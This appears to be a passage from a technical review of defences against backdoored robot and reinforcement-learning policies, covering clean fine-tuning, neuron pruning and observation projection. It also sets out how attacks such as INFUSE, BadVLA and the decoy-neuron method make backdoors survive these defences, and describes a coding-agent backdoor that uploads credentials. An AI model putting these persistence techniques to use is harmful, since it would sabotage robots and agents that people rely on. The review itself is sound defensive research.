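A search finds only the kind of trigger it is designed to find. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that methods built to find a fixed pattern of pixels miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image. For a robot, such a trigger might be a certain kind of lighting. *BIRD* favours dense patches, which makes sense for images, but neighbouring entries in a list of joint velocities may be unrelated. The 5% limit in *SHINE* would discard the correct answer on Half-Cheetah, where the trigger in *BAFFLE* occupies three of 17 readings, or 18%. A defender could easily change both settings, but would have to know that they needed changing.

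The searches also rely on a drop in reward to guide them, and they work less well when the drop is small. Guo and colleagues found triggers less often in agents whose hidden behaviour was to stand still or move at random than in agents trained to lose quickly. Yuan and colleagues count an attack as unsuccessful unless it greatly reduces the reward. That criterion is reasonable in Pong, but a robot arm that inserts a battery the wrong way round may lose no reward if the reward function ignores orientation. The defender can write an explicit rule for such failures, as *Plan2Cleanse* does for falling humanoids, but only for failures they have thought of.

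The need for a simulator is the biggest obstacle for an owner who chose offline learning because they didn't have one. *PolicyCleanse*, *BIRD* and the tree search all provoke failures over hundreds or thousands of episodes, which nobody would do with a real car. A model of the robot's dynamics, learned from trusted recordings, might replace the simulator. The recordings wouldn't need to include the trigger, because a trigger of this kind changes what the policy observes without changing the physics. But the model would need to predict the results of very bad actions, which good demonstrations rarely contain.

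*SHINE* does not need a clean simulator, but the policy's owner must wait for the attacker to attack, probably about twenty times, and must still retrain the policy by trial and error in the live environment. *BehaviorGuard* and other run-time defences work without retraining.

Such an owner could still use the recovery stages of *SHINE*, which need only the policy and recordings labelled as successes or failures. The owner could then write the recovered trigger into trusted records, keep the correct actions, and retrain by behaviour cloning. *Neural Cleanse* repairs classifiers in much the same way, by fine-tuning on images that carry the recovered trigger and their correct labels. Nobody seems to have tried this on an offline-trained policy. Given the StarCraft result, it would be sensible to vary the recovered trigger and reset the neurons it activates most before retraining.

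## Does fine-tuning on clean data remove a backdoor?

Clean fine-tuning sometimes weakens a backdoor a great deal and sometimes hardly at all. Clean data contain no examples of how to act when the trigger is present, so the training never corrects the backdoor directly. If the backdoor fades, it does so as a side effect of other changes to the policy. The method is still attractive because it needs neither a simulator nor knowledge of the trigger, and many owners fine-tune a downloaded policy for their own task anyway.

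### Why the gradient misses the trigger

Consider a linear policy that outputs one torque:

π(s, z) = w · s + vz

Here s contains the ordinary readings, and z is a trigger feature that equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose poisoned training has left v at −2, so the trigger lowers the torque by 2. The owner now fine-tunes by behaviour cloning, which minimises ½(π(s, z) − a)² for each recorded action a. The gradients are

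- for w: (π(s, z) − a)s
- for v: (π(s, z) − a)z

In clean data z is always 0, so the gradient for v is exactly zero on every record, however large the error. Every value of v fits the clean data equally well, and gradient descent leaves v at −2 no matter how much clean data is collected.

Only weight decay moves v. This common setting shrinks all weights a little at each step. In its decoupled form, each step multiplies v by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. After T steps, the remaining fraction is

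(1 − ηλ)ᵀ ≈ e^(−ηλT)

With a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight decay of 0.01 and 50,000 steps, the exponent is −0.15 and about 86% of v remains. The trigger still lowers the torque by 1.72. Halving v would take about 231,000 steps, and reducing it to 1% would take 1.5 million. With a learning rate ten times smaller, 98.5% would remain after 50,000 steps. Without weight decay, v wouldn't change.

The effect on v depends heavily on how the optimiser applies the decay. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each gradient by its typical size. If the software adds the decay to the gradient before this division, the decay term is the whole gradient for v, and Adam scales it up to a step of about η. v would then get close to zero in roughly 7,000 steps. The same setting would erase weights that the policy needs in legitimate situations missing from the clean data, such as recovering from a rare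 kind of stumble.

Owners of large robot policies often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them. Weight decay then shrinks only the added matrices, so it does not affect v.

### How a deep network differs

Gong and colleagues used a trigger on the robots that consists of three median velocities, so none of its inputs is zero in clean data. A linear policy couldn't learn a separate rule for that combination, because it adds up the effect of each reading independently. A deep network can, for example with a hidden unit that activates only when all three readings are near their trigger values. The most common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs zero when inactive, and its incoming and outgoing weights then receive no gradient. A unit that only triggered states activate is therefore as well protected from clean fine-tuning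 as v.

An attacker can exploit this. *ATAAT* (2026) describes an attack on vision-language-action policies that stores the backdoor in weights that are dormant on clean data, and argues that later fine-tuning will barely update them. This is the same argument as for the linear policy, and it holds only if those weights are also dormant on the buyer's data, which may come from a different task.

A backdoor in a deep network is usually not fully protected from fine-tuning, because the hidden unit that responds to the trigger depends on features that earlier layers also compute for ordinary states. Fine-tuning changes those features to improve performance on the clean task, so the trigger may no longer activate the unit. But fine-tuning doesn't optimize for removing the backdoor, so these changes could also strengthen it.

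When the trigger is made of ordinary values, the unit also receives some gradient directly, because a few clean records activate it. Suppose the unit is active whenever three independent readings each fall within the middle 10% of their distributions. One clean record in 1,000 meets this condition, so a fine-tuning set of 100,000 records would include about 100 that activate the unit and show the correct action. But if the original dataset had 900,000 clean records alongside the poisoned ones, about 900 of them also met the condition. The network therefore already had to learn a rule narrow enough to fit most of those 900, and another 100 may not change it much.

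Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give a formula for the effect of one clean training step on a backdoor:

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η (G_backdoor · G_clean)

The backdoor loss is low when the trigger reliably produces the attacker's action. G_backdoor and G_clean are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. A training step on clean data strengthens the backdoor if these gradients point in similar directions, which makes their dot product positive, and weakens it if they point in opposite directions. A weight like v contributes nothing to the dot product because its clean gradient is zero, so the whole effect comes from weights that both behaviours use. The effect is small when G_clean is small, as it is when the policy already fits the clean data well.

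One test of clean fine-tuning used coding agents built from language models. These agents learn from recorded trajectories, much as a robot does in behaviour cloning. A comment in a code file triggered the backdoor, which made the agent upload a file of credentials to the attacker. After 3,000 updates on clean data, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% for models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Training the 7-billion-parameter model for longer on the same data reduced the rate further but didn't eliminate the backdoor.

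The backdoor's strength in the released model and how well its gradients agreed with the clean ones both helped to predict whether it survived fine-tuning. Among variants with similar gradient agreement, the success rate after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to as much as 95% for the strongest. Among variants of similar strength, backdoors with better gradient agreement generally survived better. An attacker can optimise both properties before releasing the model, even without the developer's data. For the 7-billion-parameter model, optimising them raised the success rate after fine-tuning from 20% to 74%.

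These backdoors made the model worse at ordinary tasks, which a buyer might notice. Inserting one into the largest model cut its success rate on ordinary coding tasks from 34% to 7%, before any attempt to make the backdoor more persistent.

### The test on offline reinforcement learning

Gong and colleagues fine-tuned each agent on the 10% of clean records that the poisoned ones had replaced, which the agents had never seen. They trained for 50,000 steps, a tenth of the original training length, and left the other settings unchanged. They then measured each agent's return with the trigger present for one step in every 20.

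| Task | Loss caused by the trigger before fine-tuning | Change in triggered performance after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 39.2% | +3.4% |
| Half-Cheetah | 23.4% | +8.1% |
| Walker2D | 29.9% | −0.9% |
| Carla-Lane | 17.2% | +1.2% |

The changes are probably relative to each agent's triggered performance before fine-tuning. If so, the average Hopper agent went from 60.8% of its normal performance to 62.9%, recovering about 5% of the performance lost to the trigger. The share recovered was about 6% on Carla-Lane, none on Walker2D and 27% on Half-Cheetah. If the changes are percentage points instead, the Half-Cheetah figure rises to 35%. Fine-tuning therefore left most of the loss in place in every task, but its effect on Half-Cheetah was nontrivial. Some of that improvement might come from the agents performing better in general, which the experiment can't rule out because it has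 no control group of clean agents with the same extra training.

The formula from Zhan and colleagues may explain why so little changed. The fine-tuning records were new to the agents, but they came from the same source as the clean 90% of the original training data and contained little that the agents hadn't already learned. The clean gradients were therefore probably small and would have barely changed the shared features. Like the policy, the critic can't learn about the backdoor from clean records, because none of them includes the true reward for the bad action in a triggered state.

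Gong and colleagues tested only one fine-tuning recipe, with one amount of data, one training length and the original learning rate. They also didn't repeat the more damaging 20-step burst after fine-tuning. Their result is good evidence that a short round of clean fine-tuning isn't enough, but a longer or more aggressive one might work. The partial recovery on Half-Cheetah makes longer training worth trying.

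### Backdoors in robot policies that users fine-tune

Users of vision-language-action policies commonly download a large base model and fine-tune it on demonstrations of their own tasks. *BadVLA* (2025) presents an early backdoor attack on such policies. The attacker controls the training and proceeds in two stages:

1. The attacker trains only the visual part of the network, so that images with the trigger produce very different internal features from images without it. The cosine similarity between the two sets of features fell from 0.98 to 0.21.
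2. The attacker freezes that part and trains the rest on clean data. The rest learns to act on normal features only, so it moves incoherently when the trigger produces abnormal ones.

The second stage is a form of clean fine-tuning, and for the OpenVLA policies it lasted 30,000 steps. The backdoor survived because the weights that separate the features couldn't change. With a block of pixels as the trigger, the finished policies succeeded in about 96% of clean runs and in none of the runs where the block was present.

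*BadVLA* measures attacks with a score that combines two comparisons with an unattacked policy:

score = (1 − triggered success / unattacked triggered success) × (clean success / unattacked clean success)

The maximum score, 100%, means that the policy works normally without the trigger and always fails with it, so the score isn't just the proportion of triggered runs that fail.

*BadVLA* fine-tuned each backdoored policy on new groups of tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot manipulation, to test whether the backdoors persisted. The attack scores on the new tasks ranged from 71% to 100% and averaged 93%. The policy with the lowest score succeeded in only 70% of clean runs, and the formula implies that it never succeeded with the trigger present, so its lower score doesn't indicate a weaker backdoor.

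A later group got a very different result for the same attack. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, planted backdoors in base models and then fine-tuned them on clean data for new tasks, as a user would. After this, BadVLA scored only 31.7% on LIBERO. They then built an attack called INFUSE that is meant to survive:

1. They fine-tuned a clean base model on several datasets and measured how much each module changed. The vision and language backbones and the layer connecting them changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the module that outputs actions and the one that reads the robot's joint positions.
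2. They trained only the stable modules on a mixture of clean demonstrations and demonstrations in which the robot does the wrong thing when a trigger object, such as a blue mug, is in view.
3. They fine-tuned the poisoned model on clean data and tested whether the trigger still worked.

The table gives the attack scores after clean fine-tuning. OpenVLA, π0.5 and SpatialVLA are openly available robot policies.

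| Policy and test | INFUSE | BadVLA |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA on LIBERO | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5 on LIBERO | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA on a simulated WidowX arm | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA on a real Franka arm | 79.8% | 36.6% |

The score after clean fine-tuning depended heavily on where the backdoor was. It was 42.2% when Zhou, Wei and colleagues let the poisoned training change every module of OpenVLA, and 10.8% when they put the backdoor only in the modules that normally change most.

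Even these lower scores overstate how much of the backdoors remained, because the formula also counts any general drop in a policy's performance. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the policy with the backdoor in the heavily updated modules succeeded in 76.0% of runs without the trigger and 77.5% with it. The trigger clearly had no effect, but the attack still scored 15.3%. Comparing each policy's success with and without the trigger gives an average trigger effect of about 3% for this variant and about 28% for BadVLA on LIBERO. Persistence is therefore far from universal, even when the attacker controls the training.

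It isn't clear why the two tests of BadVLA disagree so strongly. Zhou, Wei and colleagues say the attack assumes some control over the user's fine-tuning. If the original test kept the visual part frozen, as in the attack's second stage, that could explain the high scores. But for OpenVLA, the attack changes only the layer that connects vision to language, which is one of the modules INFUSE relies on staying stable. Freezing a layer that hardly changes anyway shouldn't make such a large difference.

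What the policy learns from each attack may also matter. INFUSE trains it to take particular wrong actions when it sees the trigger, while BadVLA relies on the rest of the network failing to handle unfamiliar features. Fine-tuning on new tasks might make the rest of the network better at handling them. The retest also comes from a group promoting a competing attack, and no independent group seems to have repeated it.

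The results for INFUSE also have limits. Its 79.8% score on the real arm reflects a fall from about 28% success without the trigger to 5% with it, and even the unattacked policy succeeded in only 29% of runs. Zhou, Wei and colleagues also chose the stable modules using fine-tuning runs on the same LIBERO tasks that they later used for testing. A real attacker might not be able to predict those tasks, but this probably helped them little because the differences between modules were so large.

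The paper on the attack suggests that defenders look for modules that stay unusually static during fine-tuning. This sounds unpromising, because these modules also stay static in clean models, which is why the attack uses them. Another defence audits weight changes and resets suspicious modules. Applied to 20% of the modules, it lowered the attack score only from 95.3% to 90.4%. Fine-tuning the stable modules with a higher learning rate would be a more direct countermeasure, but the paper reports no test of it.

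### A backdoor that survives without hiding in stable modules

The November 2026 attack by Huang and colleagues mostly survived fine-tuning on clean data, even though they did not try to find modules that fine-tuning leaves unchanged. Its trigger makes the robot carry out a complete task chosen by the attacker, such as placing a different object on a plate. The researchers continued training the poisoned OpenVLA-OFT policy on clean data and ran 500 clean and 500 triggered episodes at each stage.

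| Clean fine-tuning | Success at the instructed task, no trigger | Success at the attacker's task, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| 1,000 steps | 94.6% | 77.4% |
| 5,000 steps | 90.2% | 73.4% |

They point out that some of the decline in the last column probably reflects a general loss of skill, because a less skilled robot also fails more often at the attacker's task. Dividing the attacker's success by the clean success roughly corrects for this. The ratio falls from 0.91 to 0.82 after 1,000 steps and then stays at about 0.81. The first 1,000 steps therefore seem to have weakened the backdoor specifically, while the next 4,000 mainly made the policy worse at everything. The drop in the attacker's success over those 4,000 steps, from 77.4% to 73.4%, could also be chance with 500 episodes each, but the drop in clean success over the same steps is less likely to be.

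The attack's training method may have helped the backdoor survive. When clean and poisoned demonstrations updated the same weights in the usual way, their gradients conflicted 68% of the time. With the attack's separate updates, they conflicted 38% of the time, and their average cosine similarity rose from −0.10 to +0.09. The attack reduces this conflict so that the policy can learn the backdoor from very few poisoned demonstrations, but according to the formula from Zhan and colleagues, less conflict should also make the backdoor harder to remove.

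### What decides the outcome

Much of the variation between these experiments may come from how much the policy still had to learn. Most of the backdoor survived when Gong and colleagues fine-tuned on data very similar to what their agents had already seen, and in Huang and colleagues' test, where the policy already succeeded in 95% of clean runs. The coding agents and the LIBERO policies had to learn new tasks, and backdoors not designed to persist became much weaker. This fits the theory, since new tasks produce larger clean gradients and change the shared features more. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and the original BadVLA test doesn't fit the pattern.

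The learning rate and the number of steps together limit how far the weights can move. Raising either gives shared features more chance to change but also risks reducing clean performance. None of these groups reports varying the learning rate of the clean fine-tuning, so the best trade-off is unknown. Using LoRA or freezing the vision backbone leaves many of the attacker's weights unchanged.

The most effective change to the fine-tuning data would be to include states that resemble triggered ones, paired with correct actions. The trigger feature is then no longer zero, so the gradient corrects the hidden rule directly. *TMT* (2026) tested this approach for a defender who knows the trigger. It recorded the backdoored policy's actions on clean images, then trained a copy to take the same actions on matching images with the trigger added. For three attacks, including BadVLA, task success with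 the trigger present rose from at most 0.4% to between 92% and 96%, while task success without it changed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

An owner who doesn't know the trigger can only widen the range of the data and hope to include it. If the trigger is a blue mug, a few demonstrations filmed on a cluttered table might happen to contain one, and each would teach the robot to carry on with its task. Varying the objects, lighting and camera position when recording clean demonstrations would therefore be sensible. Further training by live interaction also gives the robot no practice at ignoring the trigger if the trigger never appears there.

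For policies that use sensor readings, the owner could instead alter the records by setting three randomly chosen readings to their medians and keeping the correct action. If the owner altered half of each batch of 256 records, 50,000 training steps would include each of Half-Cheetah's 680 combinations of three readings about 9,400 times. This might remove a backdoor like the one in *BAFFLE*, but an attacker could evade it by using values other than the medians, and the policy might perform worse if it learned to rely less on its sensors. Nobody seems to have tested this method on a backdoored policy.

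An owner who doesn't know the trigger also can't measure whether fine-tuning has worked, because the policy performs about the same on clean inputs whether or not the backdoor remains. They could plant a backdoor in a copy of the policy and check whether the planned fine-tuning removes it. If the planted backdoor survives, the fine-tuning is too weak. Removing it would be only weak evidence that the fine-tuning removes other backdoors, since the same fine-tuning that removed most of BadVLA's effect left INFUSE's almost intact.

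## Can pruning neurons remove a backdoor from a policy network?

Pruning has removed many backdoors from image classifiers with little loss of accuracy. The few tests on robot policies and related control models have had poor results, and nobody seems to have published a test on a policy trained by offline reinforcement learning.

Pruning a neuron means deleting it, usually by setting its weights to zero. The hypothesis is that some neurons respond mainly to the trigger, so deleting them would remove the backdoor and leave ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. Unlike clean fine-tuning, pruning can affect a neuron that is inactive on clean data.

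### Two versions of a four-neuron policy

Suppose a walking robot's policy outputs one torque, the weighted sum of four neurons' activations. The table shows the activations in two clean states and in one state with the trigger.

| Neuron | Weight | Pushing off | Swinging the leg | Pushing off, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | +0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
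| D | −3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Torque | | 2.5 | −0.5 | −2 |

A defender with only clean data would notice that D is never active and delete it. The torque with the trigger would then return to 2.5, and the clean torques wouldn't change.

Now suppose the trigger leaves D inactive and instead raises B from 0 to 4.5. The triggered torque is again −2, but the robot also needs B to swing its leg. Deleting D has no effect. Deleting B removes the backdoor but also changes the swing torque from −0.5 to +0.5, so the leg moves the wrong way.

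Fine-tuning after the deletion can repair this tiny policy exactly. With weights of 1.5 for A and −0.5 for C, both clean torques are correct again, and the triggered torque is 2.5. Fine-tuning may not fully repair a real policy, because the remaining neurons would have to fit many thousands of states instead of two.

### Fine-pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, combined deletion with fine-tuning:

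1. The defender runs clean data through the network and records each neuron's average activation in the last convolutional layer.
2. They delete neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy drops by more than a set amount (4% in the paper's tests of pruning).
3. They fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

The defender can't tell when the backdoor is gone, so they have to use clean accuracy to decide when to stop pruning. In a 2018 test on a traffic-sign recogniser, the trigger initially reduced accuracy by 99% in relative terms. After fine-pruning, it reduced accuracy by 29%, compared with 92% after fine-tuning alone.

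The same paper describes an attack that defeats the pruning step. The attacker first deletes the inactive neurons, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones, then restores the deleted neurons as decoys. On a face recogniser, pruning reduced the attack's success only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. Fine-tuning removed this backdoor because clean data also activate the neurons it uses.

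Later attacks were more successful against fine-pruning. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) tested it against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, using 500 clean images for the defence. After fine-pruning, the attacks still succeeded 56% of the time on average, and accuracy on clean images fell from 94% to 86%.

### Adversarial neuron pruning

A neuron's average activation only roughly indicates what it does. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, instead look for neurons that cause many errors when their weights change slightly. A small increase in the weights can activate a dormant backdoor neuron without the trigger. When they perturbed backdoored classifiers this way, most of the misclassified inputs received the attacker's chosen label.

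Their method gives each neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1 and solves

min over m of [α L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)]

Here L is the error on clean data, w and b are the network's weights and biases, and δ and ξ are perturbations no larger than ε. The inner maximisation finds the most damaging perturbation. The outer minimisation chooses masks that keep the error low both with and without that perturbation, and α sets the balance between these two errors. The defender then deletes neurons whose masks are below a threshold, which is 0.2 in the main tests.

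In 2021 tests on CIFAR-10 classifiers, this reduced the success rate of five attacks to below 1% and of a sixth to 4%, using 500 clean images and no fine-tuning. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points on average. But in the 2023 comparison, an attack that makes the internal features of poisoned and clean images overlap still succeeded 75% of the time. The success rate of another attack, which Li, Lyu and colleagues designed to hide backdoor neurons from pruning, fell only from 73% to 54%.

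### Reconstructive neuron pruning

Li, Lyu and colleagues' own method damages the network deliberately and watches how it recovers:

1. Unlearn: the defender trains all the weights to increase the error on clean data, until the classifier is no better than guessing. This mostly damages the clean behaviour and leaves the backdoor in place.
2. Recover: they freeze the damaged weights and learn one mask value per filter, a group of weights that produces one feature map, to reduce the error on the same data.
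3. Prune: they go back to the original network and delete the filters whose masks fell close to zero.

The recovery step can only turn whole filters down, so it can't simply reverse the unlearning and instead tends to turn down the filters that carry the backdoor. In the 2023 test on CIFAR-10, the average success rate of the 12 attacks fell from 96% to 5%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Two attacks designed against the defence still succeeded 13% and 18% of the time. The group that proposed the defence also designed these two attacks, so an independent attacker might do better.

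The paper also reports that the method struggles when the poisoning rate is 1% or less, and that it loses too much clean accuracy on lightweight networks. Both limits matter for robots, because Huang and colleagues poisoned only 1% of their demonstrations and many policies are small.

Shared neurons remain a problem for all three methods. Li, Yu and Yi (2024), in *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation*, deleted filters from a backdoored classifier one at a time and found that some deletions harmed both the backdoor and clean performance, as with neuron B. An attacker who controls training can force this overlap. Tan and Shokri tested pruning against such an attack, choosing neurons by comparing activations with and without the trigger, which most defenders can't do. Removing the backdoor completely still cut accuracy to about 20%, where guessing would give 10%.

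### What changes in a policy

Policies for tasks like Half-Cheetah often have only two hidden layers of 256 neurons, whereas the ResNet-18 classifier that Wu and Wang pruned has 4,810 neurons. A small network may be able to lose fewer neurons before it performs worse. The type of layer may matter too. On a small digit classifier, Wu and Wang nearly eliminated a backdoor by deleting two neurons in a convolutional layer, and clean accuracy was 99%. Deleting 150 neurons in the fully connected layer worked less well and reduced accuracy to 92%. Policies that read joint sensors usually have only fully connected layers.

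For policies that take sensor readings as input, the closest evidence from classifiers is somewhat more encouraging. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) used a trigger in a single column of a table. The attack's success began to fall only after about 20% of the neurons had been pruned, when clean accuracy was already falling. Fine-pruning still removed the backdoor with a small final loss of accuracy. But the researchers could measure the attack's success and stop pruning at the right moment, which a real defender can't do.

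The algorithms need changes to handle continuous actions. The squared difference between the policy's action and the recorded one could replace classification error. Reconstructive pruning also needs a new rule for when to stop unlearning, because continuous actions such as torques have no equivalent of random guessing. It could stop when the policy does no better than always outputting the average recorded action.

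A loss of accuracy that is tolerable in a classifier may be disastrous in a policy, because a bad action also changes the next state. If pruning adds a 0.1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake at each step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without such a mistake is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. The defender should decide when to stop pruning by measuring the return in a simulator. Without a simulator, they can measure only how well the policy predicts the recorded actions, and that may barely change while the policy becomes much more likely to fail.

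Average activation is a misleading guide to which neurons to prune when some neurons matter only in rare but legitimate situations. Suppose one neuron helps the robot recover from a stumble and has an activation of 2 in one clean record out of 1,000 and 0 in the rest. Its average activation is 0.002, so fine-pruning would delete it early. A neuron that detects a trigger made of ordinary sensor values could have the same average. Adding recordings of stumble recoveries to the clean data would help, because it would raise the first neuron's average much more than the second's.

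Reinforcement learning can also leave some neurons inactive on every input. Fine-pruning would delete those first, so an unchanged return after many deletions is no evidence that the backdoor is gone. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) analyses an attack that takes over a path of neurons in a trained policy. On clean inputs, the backdoored policy is equivalent to the original with that path deleted. Choosing a path with small weights makes the loss of clean return hard to detect, but it should also make the backdoor easy to prune, because the policy already works without that path.

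Most actor-critic methods use only the actor, the policy itself, after training, so pruning the actor could be enough to remove the backdoor. BCQ is an exception because it also uses its critic to choose actions. Fine-tuning a pruned actor by behaviour cloning would avoid relying on a critic that learned from forged rewards.

### Tests on robots and world models

In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested pruning on imitation-learned robot policies with a backdoor triggered by a slightly altered starting position of the arm. After they pruned up to 10% of the neurons, the attack's success rate stayed above 90%, while the policy got worse at its normal task.

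This is weak evidence against fine-pruning. The paper describes the method as removing neurons with large weights, but the original method removes inactive ones. In the 2018 tests, attack success fell sharply only after the defender had pruned 68% to 82% of a layer. The robot test counts any failed task as a successful attack, so a policy damaged by pruning would score as badly as one that still has its backdoor.

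Riaño, Abad and colleagues ran a more informative test in *When the World Lies* (2026), using world models, which are learned simulators that predict how a situation changes after an action. The attacker supplies a poisoned world model, and the victim uses it for control with only clean data. In the Reacher task, a planner searches the model's predictions for a good action. In the Walker task, the victim trains a policy inside the model. "Attacker's action" in the table is the share of triggered steps on which the action closely matched the attacker's target.

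| Defence | Reacher: success without / with trigger | Reacher: attacker's action | Walker: return without / with trigger | Walker: attacker's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% / 11% | 95% | 961 / 42 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning only | 81% / 8% | 39% | 946 / 24 | 100% |
| Fine-pruning, 10% | 82% / 7% | 39% | 947 / 42 | 100% |
| Adversarial pruning, 20% | 77% / 5% | 62% | 920 / 22 | 0% |
| Adversarial pruning, 80% | 32% / 16% | 23% | 197 / 6 | 0% |

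Fine-pruning did about as well as fine-tuning alone, so deleting neurons seems to have added nothing. Adversarial pruning stopped the Walker policy from taking the attacker's action, but the trigger still ruined its return. A defender who checked only for that action would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked. With a clean world model and the same kind of fine-tuning, returns were 957 without the trigger and 955 with it, so the trigger isn't disruptive in itself.

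Riaño and colleagues argue that pruning fails here because the backdoor lies in how the model's predictions unfold, and the controller then amplifies it. An ordinary policy outputs its action directly, so its backdoor might be easier to isolate. The results are also erratic, since adversarial pruning of 10% cut the clean Walker return to 564, a much larger loss than pruning 20% caused.

Pruning tests on large vision-language-action policies are scarce. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods on two such policies, but none of the methods prunes neurons, and Syeda and Elmahallawy tested only detectors. The closest results for these policies' language-model components come from text classifiers. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025), a trigger based on writing style still flipped 28.1% of labels after the best pruning method, compared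 with 28.2% after fine-tuning at a higher learning rate.

Clean-label attacks may be even harder to remove by pruning. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) pruned classifiers built from spiking neurons, which communicate in pulses, and found that this didn't consistently weaken a clean-label attack. It attributes this to the trigger using the same neurons as ordinary inputs. That explanation can't hold for every clean-label attack, since Wu and Wang's method reduced the success rates of two of them to 4% or less on ordinary image classifiers.

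### The missing experiment

The datasets that Gong and colleagues poisoned would be a good starting point for a test on offline reinforcement learning:

1. Train CQL, IQL, TD3+BC and behaviour cloning on the poisoned data and on clean data, with several random seeds for each.
2. Delete each neuron in turn, and measure how the actions change in clean and triggered states. This would show directly whether any neurons serve mainly the trigger.
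3. Apply the three pruning methods to fresh copies, using only clean data to decide when to stop. For comparison, fine-tune some copies without pruning and delete the same number of neurons at random from others.
4. Measure the return without the trigger, with the 20-step trigger, and from awkward starting positions that test whether the robot can still recover its balance.

The clean agents need to be pruned in the same way and tested with the same trigger. Otherwise, a robot that falls because pruning has made it fragile would look like one that still has its backdoor. A successful repair would bring the poisoned agents' return with the trigger close to that of the pruned clean agents, and their return without the trigger close to its original level.

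A further test should include sequence models, which treat offline reinforcement learning as predicting the next item in a trajectory. In *TrojanTO*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that attacks based on altered rewards are largely ineffective against such models, and designed a different attack for them. The decoy attack would also be worth testing on policies that a buyer downloads already trained, because it requires control over training and an attacker who can only edit the dataset couldn't use it.

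## Can a suspect policy be run safely without retraining it?

An owner who can't retrain a suspect policy can still clean its observations or override its actions. Cleaning works well against triggers that look nothing like ordinary data, but triggers built from ordinary values usually get through. Monitoring the policy's neurons or actions catches some of the triggers that cleaning misses, but causes false alarms and delays. Much of the evidence comes from game agents trained online, and the one test on offline reinforcement learning had mixed results.

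### Projecting observations onto a safe subspace

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, clean every observation before the policy acts on it. The owner first has to run the policy somewhere that is certainly free of triggers, such as an enclosed test track:

1. The owner runs the policy there and collects n clean states.
2. They compute the covariance matrix of these states and its eigenvectors u₁, u₂, …, which are directions ordered by how much the clean states vary along them. The eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along uᵢ.
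3. They keep the d leading directions, which span the "safe subspace", and discard the rest.
4. During use, they replace each observation s with its projection, μ + Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ(s − μ), where μ is the mean clean state and the sum runs over the d directions they kept.

The method projects every observation without checking whether it contains a trigger. The projection removes any trigger that lies entirely in the discarded directions.

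Bharti and colleagues prove a limit on how much the owner can still lose. For rewards between 0 and 1, with high probability,

V* − V ≤ L/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

V* is the expected discounted return of the best policy without any trigger, and V is the protected policy's expected discounted return while an attacker shows triggers. D is the number of entries in a state, γ is the discount factor, and L limits how quickly the policy's action probabilities can change as the observation changes. The square-root term accounts for useful information lost with the discarded directions. The last term, ε, is the error from estimating the directions with a finite sample. The sample size needed for a given ε is proportional to D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), and it is larger when λ_d and λ_{d+1} are close together.

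The crucial assumption is that the attacker can add triggers only in the discarded directions, but a real attacker is free to use others. The theorem also assumes that the policy is optimal when the trigger is absent and that it chooses from a discrete set of actions, which rules out Half-Cheetah's continuous torques.

Even when the assumptions hold, the bound is loose for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100 and the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. If L = 1, the first term stays below 10 only if the total variance in the discarded directions is below one millionth. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly when clean states hardly vary in those directions.

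### A success and a failure in two dimensions

Suppose a robot has two sensors that always agree, and its clean states are (−2, −2), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Every entry of the covariance matrix is 2.5, so the eigenvalues are 5 in the direction (1, 1) and 0 in the direction (1, −1). The owner therefore keeps only the first direction, and projecting a state onto it replaces both readings with their average.

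If the trigger adds (2, −2), the state (1, 1) becomes (3, −1). The average is 1, so the policy receives (1, 1) again and acts normally.

Now suppose the attacker sets both readings to 1.5, so the state (−1, −1) becomes (1.5, 1.5). No clean state has these values, but they lie on the same line as the clean states, so the projection leaves them unchanged and the trigger still reaches the policy. The projection fails here because a subspace includes many states that the robot never visits.

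If the attacker overwrites a single reading, changing (1, 1) to (5, 1), the projection maps (5, 1) to (3, 3). This removes the disagreement between the sensors, which may disable the hidden rule, but the policy now acts as if the robot were in a very different state.

### Tests on games and on BAFFLE's agents

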